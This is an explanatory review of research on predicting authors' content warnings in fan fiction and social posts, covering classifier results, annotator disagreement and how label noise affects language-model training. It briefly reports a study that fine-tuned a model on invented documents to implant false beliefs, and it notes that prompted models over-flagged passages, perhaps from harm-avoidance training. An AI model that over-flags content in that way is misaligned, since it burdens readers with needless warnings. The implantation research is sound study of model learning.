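The score for childbirth, which includes pregnancy, differs most from the figure in the third column, presumably because stories about pregnancy use words that other stories rarely use. Death does worst among the common warnings in the table. Even with the whole story available, including the ending, XGBoost scored about the same as a program that always warns about death. Similar F1 scores don't make the two equally useful, since a classifier can match the program's score with fewer but more accurate warnings. But authors' death tags were clearly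 hard to predict from word counts.

The violence score of 0.33 is far below the 0.86 that the SVM scored on Wolska and colleagues' random sample. Part of the drop comes from the smaller share of violent works. If the earlier SVM kept its recall and false-alarm rate, its F1 would fall to about 0.64 on a collection in which only 14% of works were violent. The rest of the drop probably comes from other changes in the data. The non-violent works now carry other warnings, such as death or abuse, and probably contain a lot of blood and screaming. The label has also changed, from a warning that authors choose from a short fixed list to one that researchers inferred from free-form tags.

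When Wiegmann and colleagues merged the 36 categories into seven broad groups, XGBoost's micro-F1 rose to 0.66 and its macro-F1 to 0.56. Classifiers could often detect aggression in a story but not identify which kind. The discrimination group still scored only 0.37. Racism and ableism often depend on who says something and how, which word counts capture badly.

The researchers also checked whether warnings were easier to predict when an author had expressed them more than once. In works where at least two tags supported every warning, XGBoost's micro-F1 rose from 0.52 to 0.82, but its macro-F1 stayed at 0.30. Pornography is again the most likely explanation, since authors tag sexual practices in great detail. There is no sign that repeated tags made the other warnings more predictable.

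### The PAN competition

PAN, a workshop series on the computer analysis of texts, ran a competition on the same kind of data in 2023. According to PAN's *Trigger Detection 2023* (2023), competitors had to assign each work every appropriate warning from a list of 32, with the author's own warnings counted as correct. The organisers used 341,246 works of 50 to 6,000 words and again left out works without a warning.

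The labels were even more unbalanced than before. In *FoSIL at PAN'23*, Felser, Demus and colleagues (2023) counted 238,075 training works labeled "pornographic-content" and 150 labeled "animal-cruelty". The first label applied to about 78% of the works, so a program that gave every work only that label would have a micro-F1 of about 0.63.

Six teams entered. The most successful by macro-F1 were Sahin, Kucukkaya and Toraman (2023), in *ARC-NLP at PAN 2023*, who split each story into overlapping segments of 200 words. They used RoBERTa to turn each segment into a list of numbers, then trained a second network for each warning to go through these lists in order. This let them use the whole story despite RoBERTa's short input. Bevendorff, Borrego-Obrador and colleagues (2023), in *Overview of PAN 2023*, give the final test scores:

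| System | Macro-F1 | Micro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Segments in order (Sahin and colleagues) | 0.352 | 0.74 |
| First and last segments only | 0.350 | 0.75 |
| XGBoost, supplied by the organisers | 0.301 | 0.69 |
| Majority vote among segments | 0.228 | 0.56 |
| Majority vote, with a separate model for pornography | 0.225 | 0.62 |
| Topics and word meanings (Felser and colleagues) | 0.161 | 0.40 |
| Recurrent neural network | 0.048 | 0.63 |
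| "Pornographic-content" for every work (calculated) | 0.03 | 0.63 |

Four of the six teams did no better on micro-F1 than the program in the last row. Only two beat the organisers' XGBoost model on either measure.

The two systems that relied on a majority vote gave every segment of a story the labels of the whole story, then assigned the story a label if they predicted it for more than half of the segments. Majority voting suits warnings poorly because a single scene can justify one. A story with a murder in only one of its ten segments would not get a warning for it.

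Felser and colleagues found that a classifier can also go wrong by learning terms specific to one fandom. They looked for word pairs that were common in works with a given kind of warning and rare in works labelled only as pornographic. The pairs they kept for violence included "bubble bass", a character in the cartoon *SpongeBob SquarePants*, and those for death included "quirkless useless", which refers to people without superpowers in the manga *My Hero Academia*. A model that learns such associations may predict warnings well for works from one fandom and badly for others.

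Classifiers predict some authors' warnings much better than others, so micro-F1 and macro-F1 give very different impressions of their overall performance. Sahin and colleagues published validation results for each label, averaged over works with the label and works without it. Converted to ordinary F1, these scores are about 0.77 for pregnancy, 0.60 for suicide, 0.59 for death, 0.48 for violence, 0.21 for racism and close to zero for classism.

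These results are slightly optimistic, because the team used the same data to choose the best version of each model. Still, 0.59 for death is far above the 0.13 a program would get by always warning about it, and more than twice XGBoost's score in the earlier study. The works were shorter and the categories somewhat different, so the two studies are not directly comparable. But the improvement suggests that some of the earlier failure was due to the classifiers, not the authors' labels.

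### What the opening gives away

In the published version of their study, Wolska and colleagues cut the text at BERT's limit of 512 tokens. This normally keeps the beginning, so their BERT results are also a rough test of predicting a warning from a work's opening. They comment that the violence in longer works might have fallen outside the remaining text, which is consistent with BERT having seen only the openings. The preprint gives only the maximum length, so it is less certain that its BERT scores come from openings.

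If BERT's input came from the openings of stories, it included about 380 words of each long story, or some 6% of the median violent work in the random sample. BERT still classified 77.5% of stories correctly. Longformer, with roughly the first 3,000 words, was almost as accurate as the SVM with the whole story. Most of the information a classifier can use to predict the violence warning therefore seems to be available well before the halfway point of a typical violent work.

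However, some of those stories will have opened with a fight, so BERT recognised the violence rather than forecasting it. In others, BERT may have inferred the warning from the fictional world or the characters' names. The study doesn't record where the violence begins, so these cases can't be separated from true forecasts. The 77.5% figure is best seen as a generous estimate of how well BERT could forecast the warning in a sample where half the works carry it.

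Wiegmann and colleagues broke their scores down by length, which shows what happens as the opening becomes a smaller part of the story. These are micro-F1 scores for the 36 warnings:

| Length of the work | XGBoost, whole work | RoBERTa, up to 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 50 to 512 tokens | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| 512 to 4,096 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| 4,096 to 16,000 | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| Over 16,000 | 0.49 | 0.34 |

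RoBERTa was much better than XGBoost when it could read the whole story, but it got steadily worse as more of the text exceeded its input limit. In the longest works, it read at most 3% of the text and scored 0.34. That is no better than the 0.38 from labelling every work as pornography, although the 0.38 covers works of all lengths. RoBERTa's macro-F1 also fell by half, from 0.30 to 0.15. XGBoost did not decline in the same way, so RoBERTa's decline is not simply due to long works being harder to label. Openings seem to contain much less information about the full list of warnings than whole stories do.

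Sahin and colleagues describe the truncation most clearly. They trained BERT on the first 512 tokens and discarded the rest, and it scored a micro-F1 of 0.46 and a macro-F1 of 0.05 on the validation data. These scores are poor evidence that openings are uninformative, because BERT could have reached a micro-F1 of 0.63 by answering "pornographic-content" every time. A model that failed to learn even that was probably badly trained or badly adjusted.

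The team with the highest micro-F1 used only the first and last segments of each work, each about 500 words long. The median work had about 2,100 words, so the team's system left out roughly half of a typical story. Its input included the ending, so it was not forecasting. A system given only the first segment would have tested forecasting better than any of these did.

### Ratings and newer models

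Ratings seem to be hard to predict as well. In *Content Rating Classification for Fan Fiction*, Qiao and Pope (2022) trained classifiers on the ratings that authors gave their own stories. Accuracy was poor when the classifiers chose among several ratings and better when they chose between two. The researchers suspect that wrong labels from authors were part of the problem.

*If there's a Trigger Warning, then where's the Trigger?* (2024) provides a small comparison with large language models. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 judged whether short passages needed any of eight warnings, with the annotators' majority vote as the correct answer. GPT-3.5 averaged 70% accuracy and GPT-4 averaged 67%, while the best of the smaller, specially trained models reached 63% on the same passages, which differed from those it had trained on. GPT-4 labelled 90% of the passages in the death set as needing the warning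 and was right only 56% of the time. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are now several generations old, and the test used annotators' judgements instead of authors' warnings, so it doesn't show how well a current model would predict what an author put in the header.

*Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems* applies the same 36 AO3 categories to a new collection of works for testing recommendations. This collection is also imbalanced, with 174,391 works under pornography and 67 under body-shaming, so a classifier trained on it would have the same shortage of examples for the rare categories.

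### Content warnings on social networks

Authors also label their own writing on Mastodon and Pleroma, two networks of independently run servers where people publish short posts. Users can put a content warning on a post they think may upset others. These posts might seem an easier test than fan fiction because they are short enough for a classifier to process in full.

In *Toxicity in the Decentralized Web and the Potential for Model Sharing* (2022), Zia, Raman and colleagues trained a simple bag-of-words classifier on authors' warnings for each of 30 Pleroma servers. About 5.4% of the posts in their dataset carried a warning. Most of the classifiers had a macro-F1 of 0.6 or less, which is the average of the F1 scores for posts with and without a warning. A classifier that predicted no warning for every post would get about 0.49, because it would score nearly 1 on posts without a warning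 and 0 on posts with one.

The researchers then trained the same kind of classifier on Perspective API's machine-assigned toxicity scores, and the average rose to 0.84. They conclude that authors' warnings are unsuitable for training because users disagree about what is sensitive. But the comparison is a little unfair to authors' warnings, because Perspective API computes its scores from the text alone, so another program given the same text has a good chance of reproducing them. An author's warning can also depend on things outside the text, such as an attached picture.

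The two kinds of label also measure different things. Their Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.01. For example, users put warnings on links to news about wars, which are not toxic by Perspective API's definition. *Challenges in the Decentralised Web* (2019) describes Mastodon's warning box as a way to flag spoilers, so a warning there may have nothing to do with harm.

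When Zia and colleagues flipped a quarter of the toxicity labels at random, the average score fell by only 11.9%, to about 0.74, which is still well above what the classifiers achieved with authors' warnings. The gap suggests that either the warnings are noisier than the altered toxicity labels, or the words of a post are often not the reason for its warning. The second explanation seems likely for posts that are little more than an image. It matters for pretraining because a language model trained on text would see the warning without the image that explains it.

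A later study of Mastodon, *Collaborative Content Moderation in the Fediverse* (Zia, Castro and colleagues, 2025), collected 219,577 posts from 50 servers, of which 11,074 had an author's warning. Its classifiers, which used a multilingual version of BERT, had an average macro-F1 of 0.53, rising to 0.58 when similar servers combined their models. But each server's model trained on only 128 posts, to reflect how little labelling a volunteer could do. Since about 5% of posts had warnings, each model saw only about six examples, too few to show whether Mastodon's warnings are learnable. The improvement from combining models suggests that users on different servers partly agree on what is "sensitive".

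## Whether warnings are consistent enough to learn from

Classifiers predict some authors' warnings well and others badly, perhaps partly because authors disagree about what needs a warning. If two people would label the same scene differently, no model can predict both labels from the text. A language model would face the same limit in pretraining, so it matters why authors add warnings and how much people agree about them.

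### Why an author adds a warning

The simplest reason for a violence warning is that the story contains a murder. But a cautious author may warn about a scuffle that most readers would barely notice, and AO3 allows this because its warnings mean only that a story "may contain" the material.

The use of warnings also depends on each site's customs. AO3 makes every author fill in the warning field, while Reddit leaves warnings to the poster. In *TWeddit*, Bandela, Parthasarathy and Garg (2026) studied stories about miscarriage, abortion and sexual violence from about 22 Reddit support forums and found that only 5.3% of posters added a warning. They blame limited awareness and uncertainty about which categories apply. Another possible reason is that a post on r/Miscarriage hardly needs a warning about miscarriage, since readers know the subject from the forum's name. Of the 5,000 stories in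 the dataset, 3,553 described emotional or psychological distress, one of the study's seven kinds of trigger. If the 5.3% rate holds for those 5,000, at most about one in thirteen of the stories describing such distress had a warning.

A warning can also attract readers. *Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems* compares how many "kudos", AO3's version of likes, registered users gave to works with and without each warning. The average work in the collection had 150 kudos.

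| Warning | Difference in kudos |
|---|---|
| Pornography | +34.9 |
| Abuse | +24.0 |
| Sexual abuse | +19.0 |
| Violence | +1.5 (could be chance) |
| Blood and gore | −22.9 |
| Death | −40.0 |

These are only correlations, and the popularity of particular fictional worlds could explain some of them. Still, an author who wants readers has a reason to tag a mild sex scene and to leave a death untagged. If many authors do this, AO3 will have too many warnings for sex and too few for death. That might be one reason the word-count classifiers did so badly on death.

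### What missing warnings do to a learner

Suppose that authors of violent stories add the violence warning with probability c, and that nobody adds it to a story without violence. Then

p(warning | text) = c × p(violence | text)

If c is 0.6, meaning that writers put warnings on 60% of violent stories, a model that has learned their habits perfectly will give an unmistakably violent story a 60% chance of a warning. It will give a story with an 80% chance of being violent only a 48% chance of a warning, so a program that warns only above 50% would leave that story unlabelled. But every probability shrinks by the same factor, so the model still ranks stories correctly by how likely they are to be violent, and anyone who knew c could correct the probabilities by dividing them by it.

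Missing warnings also distort the test scores. A perfect detector of violence would flag every violent story, but if c is 0.6, 40% of those flags would count as mistakes because the stories have no warning, and the detector's F1 would be 0.75. Real classifiers may therefore score poorly partly because some stories that deserved a warning didn't have one.

The absence of a label is less ambiguous for AO3's four fixed warnings than for its free-form Additional Tags. An author who uses none of the four must state either that none applies or that they have chosen not to warn. Additional Tags require no such statement, so a story without a suicide tag may contain no suicide, or its author may not have thought to add the tag.

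### Three people and the same five sentences

Authors who try to warn honestly might still disagree about what needs a warning. *If there's a Trigger Warning, then where's the Trigger?* tested this on 4,135 five-sentence passages of fan fiction. The researchers had GPT-3.5 list words and phrases that might upset someone sensitive to each of eight subjects (violence, death, war, abduction, racism, homophobia, misogyny and ableism). They then searched AO3 stories for those terms and took the sentence with the match plus two on either side.

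Three annotators judged each passage for one subject. The instructions for death were to imagine having "suffered through death in the past" and wanting a warning before reading about it. The annotators were computer science students, and none was clinically affected by any of the subjects.

| Annotators who wanted a warning | Passages | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,234 | 54% |
| One | 935 | 23% |
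| Two | 613 | 15% |
| All three | 353 | 9% |

When at least one of the three people wanted a warning, all three did in fewer than one case in five. Many of the cases that all three rejected were easy to judge, because words like "hit" and "occupy" turned up a lot of irrelevant passages.

The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the disagreement they observed with the disagreement they would expect by chance:

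α = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. We can calculate alpha from the table. Two annotators of the same passage disagreed 25.0% of the time. About 26% of all votes were for a warning, so two votes drawn at random from all the votes would differ 38.4% of the time. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.250 / 0.384 ≈ 0.35, the figure the researchers report. Annotators of the same passage disagreed only about a third less often than they would by chance.

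Alpha ranged from 0.22 for war to 0.52 for racism. The score for racism may overstate agreement, because one annotator disagreed so consistently with the other two that the researchers had someone else redo that annotator's work. They don't report replacing an annotator for any other subject.

Some of the disagreement comes from annotators having different thresholds for a warning. On violence, one annotator wanted warnings for 9% of passages and the other two for 25%. On abduction, one wanted them for 47% and the others for 20%. The annotators often disagreed on passages that had fantasy settings, mentioned the subject only in the background or combined it with another, such as violence with death.

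The study measures agreement among readers of short extracts and doesn't compare their judgments with authors'. Agreement could well be higher on whole works, because an author knows the whole story and a novel full of battles is easier to judge than five sentences about a soldier. But the researchers doubt that an author can judge equally well for every reader.

### How models did on the passages

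The researchers then tested five versions of RoBERTa, which they trained on the annotated passages, and six language models, which they prompted with the annotators' instructions and two examples. To see what happens when the vocabulary changes, they split each list of phrases in half. In the easier test, training and test passages came from both halves. In the harder one, they trained on passages found with the first half and tested on passages found with the second.

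In the table, a passage counts as needing a warning if at least two annotators thought it needed one. Half of the test passages met this threshold, so guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Accuracy, familiar phrases | Accuracy, unfamiliar phrases | Share flagged, familiar phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, one model per warning | 68% | 57% | 28% |
| RoBERTa, one model for all eight | 71% | 57% | 21% |
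| GPT-3.5 | 70% | 69% | 75% |
| GPT-4 | 70% | 65% | 76% |
| Mixtral | 74% | 71% | 61% |
| Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 63% | 63% | 80% |

When a single vote was enough, the RoBERTa model for all eight warnings did even better on familiar phrases, at 82%, but dropped to 61% on unfamiliar ones because it had relied heavily on particular words. For racism, the first half of the list consisted mostly of slurs, while the second had phrases like "model minority" and "go back to your country". When two votes were required, the model flagged no passages in the harder tests for racism, homophobia, misogyny and ableism, so it scored 50% on each. A language model pretrained on text with such labels would learn from far more varied examples, which ought to make this failure less likely.

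The prompted models had the opposite fault. Most marked well over half of the passages as needing warnings, and the researchers suggest that training to avoid harm may have made them oversensitive. A model trained on machine-assigned labels instead of authors' warnings would learn to predict these extra warnings.

Mixtral's errors clustered where annotators disagreed. It was right about only 30% of the passages with exactly one vote. A single annotator would match the majority on roughly 85% of a balanced test, partly because the annotator's own vote is part of that majority. Mixtral's 74% is therefore closer to human performance than it looks.

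### Newer models and narrower questions

These prompted models date from 2023 and early 2024. In the closest newer test, Bandela and colleagues gave two models from later in 2024 the definitions of the seven kinds of trigger and a few labelled Reddit stories. GPT-4o-mini reached a macro-F1 of 0.78 and Llama 3 8B reached 0.72. Those models are also old by now, and nobody seems to have repeated either test with a current one. A better model could correct the mistakes about clear cases, but it still couldn't match all three people's labels where they disagree.

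People agreed more about the Reddit stories than about the fan fiction passages. Two of the Reddit study's researchers labelled 500 stories, and their Cohen's kappa was between 0.66 and 1.00 in every round they report. For the fan fiction passages, kappa between pairs of annotators averaged only 0.28 to 0.41. The two researchers discussed their disagreements after each round, which would have raised their scores. They also answered a narrower question, because their definition of aggression required physical harm and excluded verbal abuse, whereas the fan fiction annotators had to decide whether a text would hurt a vulnerable reader.

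People may therefore agree fairly well about what a text contains but much less about whether it needs a warning. On AO3, the four fixed warnings are probably more consistent than tags that each author uses in their own way, because the fixed warnings have written definitions.

Definitions also differ between communities. A classifier trained on fan fiction warnings had a macro-F1 of only 0.37 on the Reddit stories, compared with 0.76 for the best model trained on Reddit. This gap reflects differences in both the writing and who labelled it. Real accounts of miscarriage use different language from fan fiction, and the Reddit labels came mostly from GPT-4o-mini, with people correcting the uncertain ones.

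### Viewers' votes

Asking many people can even out differences in individual judgement, and Does the Dog Die does this with questions such as "Does a parent die". *Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems* covers 32,604 films and 137 of these questions, and treats an answer as clear if at least 75% of the votes agree.

| Result | Film–question pairs | Share of all pairs |
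|---|---|---|
| Clear yes | 155,852 | 3.5% |
| Clear no | 761,303 | 17.0% |
| Unclear | 36,080 | 0.8% |
| No votes | 3,513,512 | 78.7% |

Among the pairs with any votes, fewer than 4% were unclear. This figure probably overstates the agreement, since a pair with a single vote counts as unanimous. But most of the questions are about what happens in a film rather than whether it might upset someone, and people should find it easier to agree on what happens.

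Averaging can help even with the vaguer question. If the reliability of one vote is α, a standard formula gives the reliability of the average of k votes:

reliability = kα / (1 + (k − 1)α)

With α at 0.35, three votes combined have a reliability of 0.62, and ten have 0.84. An author's header is a single vote by someone who knows the work unusually well and has an interest in who reads it.

Votes also distinguish "no" from "nobody answered", which authors' tags can't do. In the same dataset, every missing AO3 tag has to count as a clear no. In the film data, 3.5% of the pairs would have a warning if we counted unanswered questions as "no", but the share is 16.3% among answered questions. The true figure is probably somewhere in between, because people are more likely to vote on questions that are relevant to the film.

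These votes are of little use for pretraining, though. The page doesn't include the films' dialogue or images, so a model can't learn from the votes what a frightening scene looks like in prose.

### How reliable a label has to be

A language model can learn what a label means even if the label is wrong fairly often. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, using labels that initially had no meaning. They fine-tuned Pythia, an open language model with 2.8 billion parameters, in two stages on facts about famous people.

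In the first stage, each person had an alias made of random letters. The model saw definitions such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", in which "xyz" is the alias and "qwerty" is a tag, another random string. It also saw questions and answers about the aliases, for example that xyz was a queen. One tag always came with true definitions, which matched the answers, and another always came with false ones. The definitions and the questions were in separate documents, so the model could learn which tag to trust only by connecting them.

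In the second stage, the model saw definitions of new aliases, some with each tag, but no questions. When the researchers then asked it about these aliases, it did better on those defined with the reliable tag, although nothing in the second stage rewarded it for treating the tags differently. The first stage had changed how much it learned from definitions with each tag. The researchers call this implicit meta-learning because the model learned something about how to learn without being trained to. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) interprets the effect as the model inferring how reliable a source is from the rest of its training data.

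The researchers then made the tags less reliable. Tags that were right half the time had no effect, as we would expect, and the effect grew as the tags became more reliable. A label that is usually right can even override the evidence in a particular case. When the tags were right 95% of the time, the model learned false definitions with the good tag better than true definitions with the bad tag, even though the training questions contradicted the false definitions.

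The effect depended heavily on word order. It was clear when the person's name came last, after the tag and the alias. When the alias came after the name, the model mostly failed to learn the definitions, which fits the reversal curse. When the tag came at the end, the effect disappeared on one kind of question and was weaker on another. A header above a story comes first, like a tag at the front, which is the more favourable position.

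There are several reasons to be cautious about this result. The effect was small, first appeared at about a billion parameters, and weakened when the model processed more examples before each update. On one test, definitions with a new tag did better than those with the reliable tag, which the researchers can't explain. Most importantly, the tags marked truth, not harm. A content warning describes the kind of text that follows, and a story can be violent without being less reliable.

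A later experiment found that even plainly labeling documents as false can have little effect on whether a model believes them. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on thousands of invented documents that asserted a false claim. In one version, each document began with a notice that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. The notice reduced belief in absurd claims, such as a wrong law of gravity, but made little or no difference to more plausible ones. When asked directly, the model could easily tell from the notice that the documents were false. Making the people and institutions in the documents look more or less credible had no strong effect either.

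In Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiment, the model had already seen which tag led to right answers, while Slocum and colleagues' notice had only its wording. If this difference explains the results, a warning's reliability across many stories would matter more than how clearly it is written. Both the tags and the notice concerned whether text was true, so it is a guess that warnings about harm behave the same way.

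### Whether the noise averages out

A defender of human labels can reply that this disagreement hardly matters at the scale of AO3. One author warns about a nosebleed and another doesn't warn about a stabbing, but over millions of stories these differences average out, and a model learns when the typical author would warn.

The reply works for differences between individuals. It fails when the chance of a warning depends on the kind of story. Suppose that authors warn about 90% of violent scenes in family dramas but only 30% of those in war stories, because readers of war stories expect battles. The constant c then becomes a function of the text:

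p(warning | text) = c(text) × p(violence | text)

The model assigns 30% to a war story that is certainly violent and 36% to a family drama with only a 40% chance of violence, so it ranks the drama as the greater risk. Random omissions left the ranking correct, but these omissions reverse it, and more data would only reinforce the error.

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested a similar contrast with mathematics. Small models trained from scratch on problems that each appeared twice, once with the right solution and once with a wrong one. A model that simply copied the frequencies would give the right solution 50% of the probability that it assigned to all the candidates. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave it 59.0%. When every error followed the same false rule, the figure was 48.8%, so the model had no preference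 for the truth. (One rule of a different design did leave a slight preference.)

Random errors also did limited harm when they outnumbered correct solutions. With four wrong solutions for each right one, a model that copied the frequencies would give the right one 20%, but this model gave it 36.1%. Consistent errors did much more harm. When a single false rule produced 60% of the solutions, the model preferred the false solution in 72% of comparisons. Mathematics has internal checks that fiction lacks, so we might expect a model to be misled more easily when stories consistently omit warnings.

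It is hard to say how much of the noise in real warnings comes from individual quirks and how much from customs. The annotators' different thresholds look like quirks, which should largely cancel out. The near absence of warnings on Reddit is a custom, and any general reluctance to give away a death would be one too. The annotators' low alpha is therefore a fairly small problem for the first view, but customs are a more serious one.

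*No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026), a paper on errors in scientific datasets, argues that statistics alone can't expose a systematic error once it is in the majority. That takes other knowledge, such as where each value came from. A language model has some of this knowledge for AO3, because the header also names the fictional world. It could learn that authors in one fandom warn about blood while those in another don't. This would help it predict headers, but to detect violence that a whole fandom leaves unmarked, it would have to learn from people who don't share the custom, such as a reviewer who was shocked by the violence.
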